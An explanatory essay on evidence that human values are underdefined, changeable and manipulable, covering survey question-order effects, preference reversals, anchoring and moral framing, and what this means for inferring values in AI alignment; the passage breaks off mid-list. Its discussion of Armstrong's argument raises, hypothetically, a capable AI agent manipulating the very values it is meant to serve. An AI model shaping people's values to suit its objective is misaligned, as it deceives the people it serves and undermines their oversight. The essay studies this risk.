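# Underdefined, changeable and manipulable human values: the evidence, and what it means for eliciting or extrapolating them

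## What the claim says and where it comes from

To call human values underdefined, changeable and manipulable is to claim that people have no settled view on many questions, that the views they do have shift, and that other people, or perhaps machines, can push those views in a direction they choose. This contradicts the common assumption that people's values are already complete and only need to be discovered. The wording comes from Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, chiefly survey research, psychology, economics and ethics.

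Armstrong's opening example, in his 2017 post *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, is an American survey experiment from the early Cold War. Interviewers asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters come in and send home the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let American reporters do the same. Some respondents heard the question about Communist reporters first and others heard it second. Armstrong gives these shares in favour:

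| Order of the questions | Admit Communist reporters | Admit American reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Communist reporters first | 36% | 66% |
| American reporters first | 73% | 90% |

Accounts of the experiment differ slightly. Armstrong and *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) both date it to 1950 and give the same 36 and 73 percent, but 1950 is when Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published the result. *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) dates the experiment to 1948 and gives 37 percent instead of 36, which rounding could explain. It reports only the answers about Communist reporters, so the 66 and 90 percent rest on Armstrong's account and are less well supported.

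Each person answered in only one order, so nobody in the experiment changed their mind. But if the two groups were alike to begin with, at least 37 people in every hundred would have answered the question about Communist reporters differently if the order were reversed. The true share could be higher, because people who shift in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, found this kind of cancelling on questions about taxes and about confidence in business.

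Survey researchers usually explain the journalist result by a norm of evenhandedness. Respondents who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters see, on hearing the next question, that fairness requires the United States to admit Russian ones. According to Stark and colleagues, this happens only when respondents accept the norm, like one party better than the other, and do not think of the norm until the second question. Even if these Americans already valued fairness, it only requires the two answers to match and leaves open what they should be. A similar experiment from 1947, on who may give money to political campaigns, illustrates this. When interviewers asked about labour unions first, 23 percent of respondents would let unions contribute and 24 percent would let businesses. When they asked about businesses first, 14 percent would let businesses contribute and 16 percent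 would let unions. Both groups treated unions and businesses almost alike, but support for both was higher when the question about unions came first.

### The terms

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another at a particular time. A value is a general and lasting standard by which a person ranks many options. For example, someone who held press freedom as a value might have had a preference in 1948 for admitting Communist reporters. Elicitation is any procedure, such as the 1948 poll, that obtains a person's values by asking, observing or measuring. Extrapolation means working out what a person would value under conditions not yet met, such as more knowledge or longer thought. An example would be estimating what the poll's respondents would have said after a month considering the arguments.

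In *Defining the ways human values are messy*, Armstrong (2018) treats preferences, values and morals as one thing, since each ranks some state of the world or course of action above another. He adds that people usually regard their values as more fundamental and closer to their identity. He then defines four words that he had been using loosely.

Values are contradictory when a person has strong opinions that conflict, such as enjoying food and also wanting to be thin. Values are underdefined when a person has no strong opinion about something and may give very different answers depending on the phrasing, for instance whether a choice is described as saving lives or as letting people die. New technologies produce many such cases, because people's old values don't obviously apply and have to be extended by analogy.

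Armstrong says that underdefined values become contradictory as the competing values get firmer, so there is no sharp line between the two. A respondent might have mild attachments to both press freedom and national security. Her values about Communist reporters are then underdefined, and the first question she hears may bring only one attachment to mind. If both attachments grow stronger, question order stops affecting her answer, but she now faces a dilemma. The difference matters for elicitation. A person with contradictory values can report both of them accurately but lacks a rate at which to trade one against the other, while a person with underdefined values may simply report whichever consideration came to mind.

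Values are changeable when they shift with social pressure, group loyalty, a new role in life or new information, in which Armstrong includes fiction. He suspects that people fail to notice most of these shifts in themselves. A commenter on the 2018 post, zulupineapple, objected with an example from his own life. He used to value food above his weight, but after he grew fat and had health problems, he came to value his weight more. He argued that this change was learning and not messy at all. Change alone is not a defect, so anyone who wants to discount a changed value needs another reason, such as how the change came about.

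Values are manipulable when a capable agent can exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push them in a particular direction. Armstrong treats manipulable values as a subset of changeable ones, with a different emphasis, and the agents he has in mind include both skilled humans and advanced AI. For example, a pollster in 1948 who wanted to report a majority for admitting Communist reporters could have produced one by asking the question about American reporters first.

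### Three things that resemble underdefined values

A person may have a settled value without having discovered it. Someone who has never been to sea, for example, may be bound to hate it. The same commenter thought that much of the apparent disorder is of this kind, because people are bad at predicting consequences, and someone who could live for a while in each of two alternatives would have a much firmer preference afterwards. That may be true, but a firmer preference isn't necessarily one she already had. She had a preference to discover if she would end up preferring the same alternative whichever she tried first, but if she would prefer whichever one she happened to try first, the experience created the preference. This is path dependence, where the end point of a process depends on the order or route taken to reach it.

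People may also have a settled value that the survey measures badly. This is harder to exclude than Armstrong's example suggests, because wording changes answers even to questions about definite facts, such as family income. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, describe telephone interviews that established family income through a series of yes-or-no questions. When the questions began at $5,000 and worked upwards, 37.5 percent of respondents reported $15,000 or more, compared with 63.7 percent when the questions began at $25,000 and worked downwards.

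Kalton and Schuman distinguish factual questions from others by whether the answers can be checked. A factual question, such as one about income, has a true answer for each person that someone could, at least in theory, find from another source, such as a payslip. An opinion question has no such source, so researchers can only compare one wording with another. Someone who believes that people have settled values could accept this and still say that the opinion exists. They should then expect a person to give the same answer when she sees both wordings side by side, and to give it again next month. If she does not, a researcher can still average the results from the two question orders and report that about 55 percent of Americans favoured admitting Communist reporters, but nothing about the respondents makes it correct to weight the two orders equally.

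The remaining case is a pair of options that a person cannot rank. Suppose someone has thought for a long time about becoming a nurse or a carpenter and prefers neither. Perhaps she ranks them exactly equal. Philosophers check this with a small-improvement test, in which they make one option slightly better and see whether she then prefers it. If she ranked nursing and carpentry exactly equal, she should prefer nursing with an extra $300 a year to carpentry, since she prefers it to nursing without the extra money. Often the extra money changes nothing. Then either she has no ranking of nursing as better than, worse than or exactly as good as carpentry, or she has one but is so unsure of it that $300 makes no difference to her. The test cannot show which.

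A person who doesn't rank two options may consistently answer "neither" when asked which she prefers, however the question is worded. When a question is underdefined, people do give an answer, but their answer changes with the wording. The two cases can look the same when somebody forces a choice, because a person without a ranking has to choose on some basis, and the wording may supply it. Armstrong allows for such gaps, noting that preferences need not form a total order, which is a ranking that covers every pair of options.

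### Armstrong's argument

In the 2017 post, Armstrong follows the survey with a general argument about any agent that tries to serve human values. He does not number the steps, but they are roughly as follows.

1. On many questions nothing yet settles what a person values.
2. Whatever comes to settle it depends on contingent facts, meaning facts that could easily have been otherwise.
3. A sufficiently capable agent can control those facts, and so can control the values that result.
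4. Without some process that depends on such facts, the values stay unsettled, and an agent that wants to maximise them has nothing definite to aim at.
5. So making human values precise requires choices, and those choices are not value-free.

The evidence that values are unsettled comes mainly from experiments that vary a question and compare the answers, including psychologists' work on constructed preferences, which people form while answering. The claim that many values are unsettled needs some care. Kalton and Schuman note that researchers have often looked for order effects between opinion questions and found none, even when the questions were on similar subjects. Where effects do appear, they tend to be stronger for some respondents than others. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, found that in eight of ten examples they occurred wholly or mainly among people who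 had given particular answers to the earlier question.

One of Smith's examples is a 1980 repeat of the journalist experiment, in which the order effect was considerably smaller than in 1948, according to Stark and colleagues. Among respondents who would admit Communist reporters, 96 percent would also admit Americans in one question order and 99 percent in the other. Among those who would keep Communists out, the figures were 22 and 40 percent. (Smith's text and table differ on which order gave which figure, and the groups were small.) This fits Armstrong's guess that some people had a firm commitment to a free press while others had only soft versions of several values, but the support is weak because question order also changed who fell into each group.

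Armstrong also thinks that people are most changeable on issues they have thought about least. On two other sets of questions, Smith found large order effects among people in the middle of the scale, and he suggested that many of them had no fixed attitude. The only sign of low interest or knowledge he found in this group was a higher rate of non-voting, and only for one of the two sets. He called his explanation "plausible, but unproven". Stark and colleagues measured order effects in 12 countries and found that education made no difference to them, though one might expect more educated people to have thought more about an issue. Armstrong's best support for the word "many" may come from future issues. Nobody today has a view on the political disputes of a distant future century, just as the subjects of Richard the Lionheart had none on medical tort reform.

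The evidence relevant to the second step comes from studies that track how people's values change with age and role, and from experiments that give people more facts, more time or other people to talk to. Armstrong offers observations more than data here. He says that people fit a new issue into one of a few moral frameworks, that mood, bias or group loyalty may decide which one, and that a position someone took up almost by accident can become part of their identity once others attack it. He extends this to professional philosophers because ethical disputes rarely end in agreement. That inference seems weak, since disputes may also last because the questions are hard. The second step would fail if people who started with different values and reflected in different ways reliably arrived at the same values. Coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should act on what people would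 want if they knew more and thought longer, depends on a good deal of such convergence.

Research on persuasion by humans, and now by AI systems, addresses whether an agent can control the contingent facts. It is limited as a test of Armstrong's premise in two ways. First, the premise concerns a "sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent", so experiments with existing persuaders can show that it is already true but can hardly show that it is false. Second, people can change their answers without changing their values. The order of two questions changed the answers of 37 percent of a sample, but that result does not show what those people believed a week later.

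The fourth step rests more on theory than on experiment. It rules out an obvious solution, forbidding the agent to influence how people form their values and having it serve the values they already have, because people do not yet have values on the questions at issue. The relevant theory concerns how much anyone could learn about a person's values from unlimited observation of her choices, and what an agent does when it can affect the process from which it learns. Armstrong says that this second problem, of an agent able to manipulate the values it was supposed to maximise, led him to look for ways round it.

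Armstrong supports this philosophical conclusion with a small example, which is whether the way people behave when drunk reveals their true values. He answers by asking whether you want it to. Giving weight to drunken wishes is a decision, and whoever makes it will probably be sober. A commenter under the 2017 post suggested leaving people's inconsistencies alone and building AI systems that present the world to people in ways they would approve of. The reply was that deciding how to do this amounts to choosing among human values, though some ways of doing it are better than others. If so, someone may have to choose how to count drunken wishes and could still choose badly.

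## Answers that depend on how the question is asked

If a person has a settled preference, equivalent ways of eliciting it should rank the options in the same order. Someone who prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo should choose Rome when a travel agent offers her one or the other, and should name a higher price for Rome when asked what each trip is worth to her. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, calls this requirement procedure invariance.

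In the early Cold War poll about foreign reporters, hearing about American reporters first gave respondents something relevant to think about, so the poll didn't test procedure invariance alone. Psychologists found a cleaner test in gambling, where they could ask a person about the same two bets twice and change only whether she chose between them or put a price on each.

### Choosing a bet and pricing it

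Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 99% chance to win $4 | 1% chance to lose $1 | gain of $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance to win $16 | 67% chance to lose $2 | gain of $3.94 |

Suppose a woman says she would rather play the safer bet than the long shot. An hour later, an experimenter tells her that she owns a ticket for each bet and asks for the lowest price at which she would sell each one. She says $4 for the safer bet and $8 for the long shot. This is a preference reversal, because her prices rank the bets in the opposite order from her choice.

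A person who sticks to all three answers can lose money without playing either bet. The experimenter sells her the long shot for $8, the value she gave it. He then lets her swap it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for the $4 she asked. She now owns neither bet and is $4 poorer, and he can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between pairs of bets and later priced each bet, all with imaginary money. Of these students, 127 reversed at every opportunity, asking more for the long shot in every pair from which they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 83 percent of the students never made it. The students were not indifferent when they chose. They rated the strength of each preference from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), and their ratings for choices of the safer bet averaged 3.10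 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

Another of their experiments used real payouts and only 14 students, each of whom received long individual instructions. The students saw every pair three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the final one. Six still reversed at every opportunity, and five did so sometimes. The experimenter then interviewed these eleven and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so once they understood the money pump. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets. So most of these students wanted a single ranking, which doesn't mean they already had one.

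In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In one pair of bets, the safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, each worth 25 cents, and otherwise lost 24. The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and otherwise lost 5. According to Slovic, the gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but 87 percent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot.

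This probably happens because people use one method to price a bet and another to choose between bets. Someone who has to name a price starts from the amount she could win, which is already in dollars, and reduces it to allow for the odds and the possible loss. She usually reduces it too little, which matters most for a long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the size of the possible losses affected which bet people chose but had no such effect on their prices, while the size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter pointed out that his chance of winning was far below one half, he admitted he had not been thinking about the odds.

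Economists had good reason to doubt this, since most of their theories assume that one set of preferences determines both choices and prices. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to "discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed thirteen possible flaws, including the chance that participants behave oddly when they know the experimenter is a psychologist. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and controlled for the order of the tasks, but the reversals remained. Later experimenters raised the stakes, and one put the money on a desk in front of the participant, which lowered the rate of reversals somewhat but did not eliminate them.

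A reversal could still have either of two causes. The woman in the example may have reported all her preferences accurately, in which case they run in a circle. She would prefer the long shot to a sum between her two prices, such as $6, and $6 to the safer bet, but the safer bet to the long shot. Or her preferences may not run in a circle, and asking her for a price may have drawn out a different ranking than asking her to choose.

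Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated these explanations by also having people choose between each bet and a sum of money. If the woman takes $6 instead of a long shot she just priced at $8, her price and her choice are inconsistent. The experiment produced reversals at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. Only about a tenth of them came from circular preferences, while nearly two thirds came from overpricing the long shot, which means pricing it above an amount that people would choose over it. Slovic adds that "overpricing" only describes the direction in which price and choice differ, and doesn't imply that the choice is the true preference and the price is the mistake.

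The exact shares are less certain than they look. Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, point out that participants in the 1990 experiment had no incentive to price each bet accurately, because only the order of the two prices could affect what they won. A few preset sums of money could also miss the range in which a person's preferences are circular. However, other evidence suggests that pricing contributes to reversals. They fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners, so that prize and price were no longer both in dollars.

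Reversals also occur without gambling. Tversky and colleagues asked people about two payments, $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years. When asked to choose between them, 74 percent chose the earlier payment. When asked for the smallest immediate sum they would accept instead of each payment, 75 percent named a larger sum for the later one.

Slovic concludes from such results that people often construct their preferences while answering, instead of retrieving them from memory. They still bring some preferences to the task, since everyone in these experiments preferred more money to less and better odds to worse. But they seem to have lacked a fixed rate for trading a better chance against a bigger prize, and the task supplied one. The experimenters chose bets of nearly equal average value, where a small change in that rate is enough to change the ranking. The results are therefore weak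 evidence of how often people's preferences would reverse when one option is clearly better.

### Prices that follow a random number

A more radical possibility is that people don't know even roughly what ordinary things are worth to them. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. The students wrote down whether they would buy each product for the dollar amount given by the last two digits of their social security number, an ID number unrelated to the products. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might really have to buy at that price. The table shows the average answers of the fifth of students with the lowest numbers and the fifth with the highest.

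| Product | Lowest fifth | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so each average is rough, but the effect was statistically significant for all six products. The students' relative preferences were much steadier. More than 95 percent valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

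Ariely and colleagues explain this by supposing that a person begins with a range of acceptable prices. For instance, she might find anything between $5 and $30 reasonable for the average wine. That range does not determine whether she would pay $25, but if she is asked and says yes, she will also pay at least $25 for the rare wine, because she knows it is better. Her answers are then consistent, and an observer who saw only those answers could easily conclude that she had known all along what wine was worth to her. Ariely and colleagues call this combination of an arbitrary first answer and consistent later ones coherent arbitrariness. If they are right, consistency is weak evidence that a person had a preference before anyone asked.

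One objection is that the students lacked information, since they had not tried the products. So in another experiment, the researchers first played 132 people an unpleasant 30-second sound over headphones, so that they all knew what it was like. They asked some of them whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for hearing the sound again, over nine trials with real payments. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those first asked about 10 cents.

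Later attempts to repeat these results have found weaker effects or none. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) used the same method and found only very weak effects with common consumer goods and none with simple lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) repeated the experiment with the unpleasant sound and found a much smaller effect than the original.

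Psychologists call the arbitrary number an anchor. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, estimate how much anchors matter. Maniadis and his co-authors combined 53 studies of prices and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. *50 Years of Anchoring* covers judgements of all kinds, including estimates of facts. Across 2,603 measurements, it finds a large overall effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which means that the average person who saw a high anchor gave a higher answer than about four fifths of those who saw a low one. But the published version, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, reports that the effect is smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number. It also reports smaller effects when people have incentives to answer well, whereas Maniadis and his co-authors found that payment made no clear difference.

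This pattern weakens the case that prices are arbitrary. If an anchor looks like a suggested price, a shopper can reasonably treat it as a clue to what the product is worth, so her answer may change because she has learnt something. Random numbers give no such clue, but they also have the smallest effects. Most likely, people have a range of acceptable prices, as Ariely and colleagues suppose, and a random number usually moves them within it by much less than the factor of three in the original experiment.

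### Question order and moral dilemmas

Question-order experiments have held up better. Stark and colleagues repeated two of the classic ones with more than 25,000 people in 12 countries. One tested evenhandedness, the norm that survey researchers use to explain the journalist result, and the effect appeared in the countries where respondents met the conditions for it. In the other, people were less likely to support legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children if they had just answered a question about a baby with a serious defect. The usual explanation is that the woman's reason seems weaker by contrast with a serious defect. However, the effect also appeared in some countries where the conditions for this explanation were missing, so researchers can reliably repeat the effect but aren't sure why it occurs.

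Similar effects appear when people judge moral dilemmas. In two well-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a man into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man. People who have just considered the push are less willing to approve of the diversion, but considering the diversion first hardly affects what they think of the push.

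Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment*, argue that in general, order affects judgements of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when they judged the previous case unacceptable. As in Smith's survey examples, the effect depends on how people answered the earlier question. This is plausibly because a person who has rejected one sacrifice feels some pressure to reject the next. If so, her answer to the second question, on which her view was less firm, comes from her firm view about pushing the man. Professional philosophers are also subject to order effects of this kind.

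Wording matters too, though less than some famous examples suggest. McDonald, Graves, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Valence Framing Effects on Moral Judgments*, combined 146 experiments that described the same outcomes either positively, for instance as lives saved, or negatively, as lives lost. The average effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out failures. With an effect of 0.22, the average person in one group gave a higher rating than about 59 percent of people in the other, compared with 50 percent if wording had no effect. Wording therefore probably changes most people's judgements little or not at all.

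Nearly all of these experiments show each person only one version, so it is hard to say more exactly how many people change their minds. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral Framing Effects Within Subjects*, argue that such experiments cannot by themselves establish how common framing effects are, and that researchers need to show the same people both versions. But people sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, so researchers also need to know how often that happens.

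In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani, Chan and colleagues (2024) asked people in ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Only the order of the cases varied between sessions. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 percent of the time on average. They did so more often when they found the decision difficult and took longer over it.

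These changes are compatible with people having lasting moral outlooks. Helzer, Fleeson, Furr and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, found that people who were more willing than others to approve of sacrificing one person to save several tended to remain so when asked again later. A person can keep her place relative to others and still change her answer to a particular dilemma, so in the terms used here, her value may be stable even if her preference in a hard case is not.

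### Random error around a stable attitude

Perhaps the preferences are stable and only the answers are noisy. Political scientists have argued about this since Philip Converse examined interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) reported that on a typical issue only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, when tossing a coin would have produced 10. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, he thought a small group had real opinions and everyone else answered more or less at random.

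Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, give a different explanation. Any single question is a poor measure, because people misread it, lose concentration or hesitate between two answers. If these errors are random, they should largely cancel out when a researcher averages many questions on the same subject. For example, if everyone's attitude to government spending were fixed, but a single question measured it so badly that answers from two interviews had a correlation of only 0.4, the average of ten equally good questions should have a correlation between interviews of 10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4), or about 0.87. Ansolabehere and colleagues found this kind of improvement in real surveys. With enough questions, people's views on broad issues became almost as stable as their attachment to a political party.

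This is a strong reply to the claim that most voters have no political views, but a weaker one to the claim that they have no view on many particular questions. A voter who generally wants less government but has never thought about electric power will answer a question about it based partly on her general outlook and partly on whatever comes to mind that day. Averaging her answers to many questions removes the second influence and leaves the outlook. Averaging would produce the same improvement whether or not she had a hidden opinion on electric power.

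Random error also has trouble with preference reversals. If people simply made mistakes, one might expect them to make both kinds of reversal about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this with a simple model. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, *r* the probability that she makes a mistake when choosing, and *s* the probability that she makes one when pricing. The probability that she chooses the safer bet but puts a higher price on the long shot is

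*p*(1 − *r*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*r*(1 − *s*).

The probability that she chooses the long shot but puts a higher price on the safer bet is

*pr*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)*s*.

The difference between these is (2*p* − 1)(*s* − *r*). Random mistakes can therefore make one kind of reversal more common, but only if most people prefer the same bet and make more mistakes in one task than in the other.

The data did not fit. In the first experiment, people chose the safer bet and priced the long shot higher in 42.5 percent of all cases, and did the opposite in 3.1 percent. When Lichtenstein and Slovic used the observed percentages to solve for *p*, they got values of *p*(1 − *p*) between 0.27 and 0.32 in their three experiments, but no probability gives more than 0.25. Even at the closest possible value, *p* = 0.5, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, and they were not.

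Someone who believes in stable attitudes can instead say that the error is systematic, so that asking for a price always pushes people towards the long shot. That fits the results much better. But asking more often and averaging the answers, which corrects random error, does not correct systematic error. For that, a researcher has to know which method is biased and by how much, and here, as with opinion questions, there is no independent record to check.

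Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, take a position between Converse and his critics. They suggest that people hold many partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from the few that are on their minds at the time. This explains why a person's answers vary between interviews, and why an earlier question can shift a whole group's answers in one direction. On this account, a person has a stable stock of considerations, but more than one answer could honestly follow from it.

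### Preferences that are probabilities

Noise may also be part of the preference itself. In a 1951 experiment that Loomes and Pogrebna describe, Mosteller and Nogee repeatedly offered people a gamble with a one-third chance of losing 5 cents and a two-thirds chance of winning a prize. One man always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. In between, he sometimes accepted, and did so more often as the prize grew. On the stochastic view of choice, his preference was a set of probabilities, and his "true" cut-off is just the prize at which he would accept half the time.

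This view easily explains why people change their minds about a kidney patient when nothing else has changed, since it predicts more changes in closer cases. It is less clear whether it also explains preference reversals. MacCrimmon and Smith suggest that a person who is unsure what a bet is worth can name any of a wide range of prices without being absurd, and that the range extends much higher for a long shot. Nobody would ask $10 for a bet that can win at most $4, but asking $10 for a bet that can win $16 is not obviously unreasonable.

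Loomes and Pogrebna tested the idea by having people make the same choices between bets and sums of money many times. They estimated the sum at which each person would choose a bet half the time and used it as that person's price for the bet. With these prices, preference reversals largely disappeared, and those that remained were small. But strong reversals returned when the same people named prices directly, because they priced all of the bets higher than their own choices implied.

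People's choices were orderly once the researchers allowed for noise, which gives some support to the idea that preferences are settled. The prices people gave were also fairly orderly, but they implied a different ranking. Noise therefore explains much of the variation within each task but not the difference between the tasks.

Collins and James (2015), in *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals*, reached a related conclusion by changing the unit in which people answered. They gave people a sum of money and asked how likely a prize would have to be for them to swap the money for a chance at it, instead of asking how much money would be as good as a given bet. Reversals became less common, and a model of stochastic choice could explain the ones that remained.

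Their other results give more reason to doubt that people have one underlying preference. Economists often describe people by how much risk they are willing to take. When Collins and James estimated this for the same people under different methods, the estimates were uncorrelated. The noisiness of a person's answers did carry over from one method to another. They also found that people who made more errors, as measured by other tests, could have fewer reversals. A method can thus produce consistent answers merely because it resembles the method researchers compare it with.

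### Preferences that practice might reveal

Charles Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals in 1979, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behaviour in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (Plott 1996). He argues that people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. People respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task, but with repetition, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome, their behaviour comes to reflect what they really want. On this view, most experiments observe people before they have had enough practice.

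Preference reversals are not a fixed feature of how people think, and the main evidence for this comes from markets. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, replaced the usual pricing task with markets of several participants. Slovic reports that their work and an earlier study by Chu and Chu finally eliminated reversals, in settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James say, more cautiously, that Cox and Grether reduced them.

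But a penalty for inconsistency gives people a reason to become consistent whether or not they have a preference to discover. A woman who loses $4 each time she goes round the money pump will soon change one of her answers, and she could stop the loss equally well by lowering her price for the long shot or by deciding that she prefers it after all. *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2003) raises a similar possibility, called shaping, in which traders adjust what they are willing to pay towards the prices they see in the market. Their behaviour would become more orderly, but different market prices would have led them to different valuations.

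Plott's view would gain support if people who started with different answers came to give the same one. Ariely and colleagues report the opposite for their unpleasant sound. Even after hearing it and naming their price repeatedly, people who had begun with the higher anchor still asked for more money than those who had begun with the lower one. But the later replication found a much smaller effect, so this result is weak evidence against Plott. There may have been little difference for experience to remove.

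The hypothesis is most convincing for things people buy often, such as coffee or petrol, where they see the results of a choice and can choose differently next time. Few of the questions in this section are like that. Nobody gets repeated practice at deciding who should receive a kidney, with prompt feedback on whether they chose well. Even if enough practice would lead people to a particular view, they have to answer without that practice.

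To decide which environmental projects to fund, public agencies commonly ask people how much they would pay for each one and compare the totals with the costs. Loomes and Pogrebna warn that if preference reversals also occur here, an agency could give priority to projects that the same citizens would reject in a direct choice. An agency could ask people to choose between projects instead, but it would need a reason to trust their choices more than the prices they state.

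## Why behaviour alone does not show what a person values

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that even if the agency knew what a citizen would do in every possible situation, it could not work out from that alone what she wanted and which of her answers were mistakes. The agency would also have to assume something about how her behaviour relates to her wants, and it could not check that assumption by watching her for longer.

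Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes someone's actions and infers what she is trying to achieve. Economists similarly infer a shopper's preferences from what she buys, a method they call revealed preference. Inverse reinforcement learning programs usually assume that people choose the best available action, or that they tend to choose it and otherwise err at random. But many human errors are systematic, as preference reversals suggest. A program that allows for systematic errors has to use the same observations to infer both what the person wants and how she goes wrong.

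### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her reward function, *R*, models what she wants by giving every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1. Her policy, *π*, is what she does in each situation. Her planner, *p*, turns the reward function into the policy, so that *p*(*R*) = *π*, and it contains all her rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make his task as easy as possible by assuming that he knows the whole policy and so can predict everything she will do.

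Any planner and reward function that together produce the observed policy could explain it. The paper's first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof simply chooses the planner that outputs *π* whatever reward function it receives. If a man drinks tea every morning, for example, an observer can suppose that he longs for coffee but has a planner that makes him drink tea regardless of what he wants. The theorem also shows that for every planner capable of producing the policy, some reward function makes it do so.

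Researchers already knew of less serious ambiguities. Doubling every number in a reward function is harmless because it changes neither the person's behaviour nor her ranking of outcomes. Other ambiguities disappear once an observer has seen a rational person act in enough different environments. If the person may be irrational, however, seeing more environments does not help, because the observer can always adjust the planner (the assumed process that turns her values into actions) to fit whatever she does in the next one.

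### A dieter and a cake

Suppose a woman walks past the cakes in a shop window but eats a slice when a friend offers her one. If her policy covers only these two situations, at least five explanations fit it perfectly.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To avoid cake | Does what she wants at the shop, but gives in to her friend |
| To eat cake | Does what she wants with her friend, but loses her nerve at the shop |
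| Cake from friends and none from shops | Always takes the best action |
| Cake from shops and none from friends | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing | Acts from habit, whatever she wants |

The two readings at the top give her opposite reward functions. An assistant who thought she wanted to avoid cake might ask her friend to stop offering it, while one who thought she wanted to eat cake might buy her some.

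A person may prefer being slim to eating cake while the cake is some way off, then reverse that preference when it is on a plate in front of her. Hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, explains the reversal. Economists usually model people as discounting the future at a constant rate, but *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) reports that researchers think hyperbolic discounting fits human behaviour better. Explaining the reversal does not show that her earlier choice expresses her real wants and that the later one was a lapse, though psychology seems to favour that view.

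Asking her does not settle what she wants, because her answer is also behaviour, and a complete policy already includes what she would say. Suppose she says that she is on a diet and regrets the slice. Someone who thinks she wants cake can still say that she talks about dieting because her friends expect it. Most people would find this explanation strained, but they would be relying on what they already believe about dieters, since both explanations fit everything she does and says.

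### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One might hope that it would rule out the stranger readings of the dieter. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it does not, using three pairs that they call degenerate:

- an indifferent planner, which outputs *π* whatever the reward function, with a reward of 0 for everything;
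- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does and 0 for anything else;
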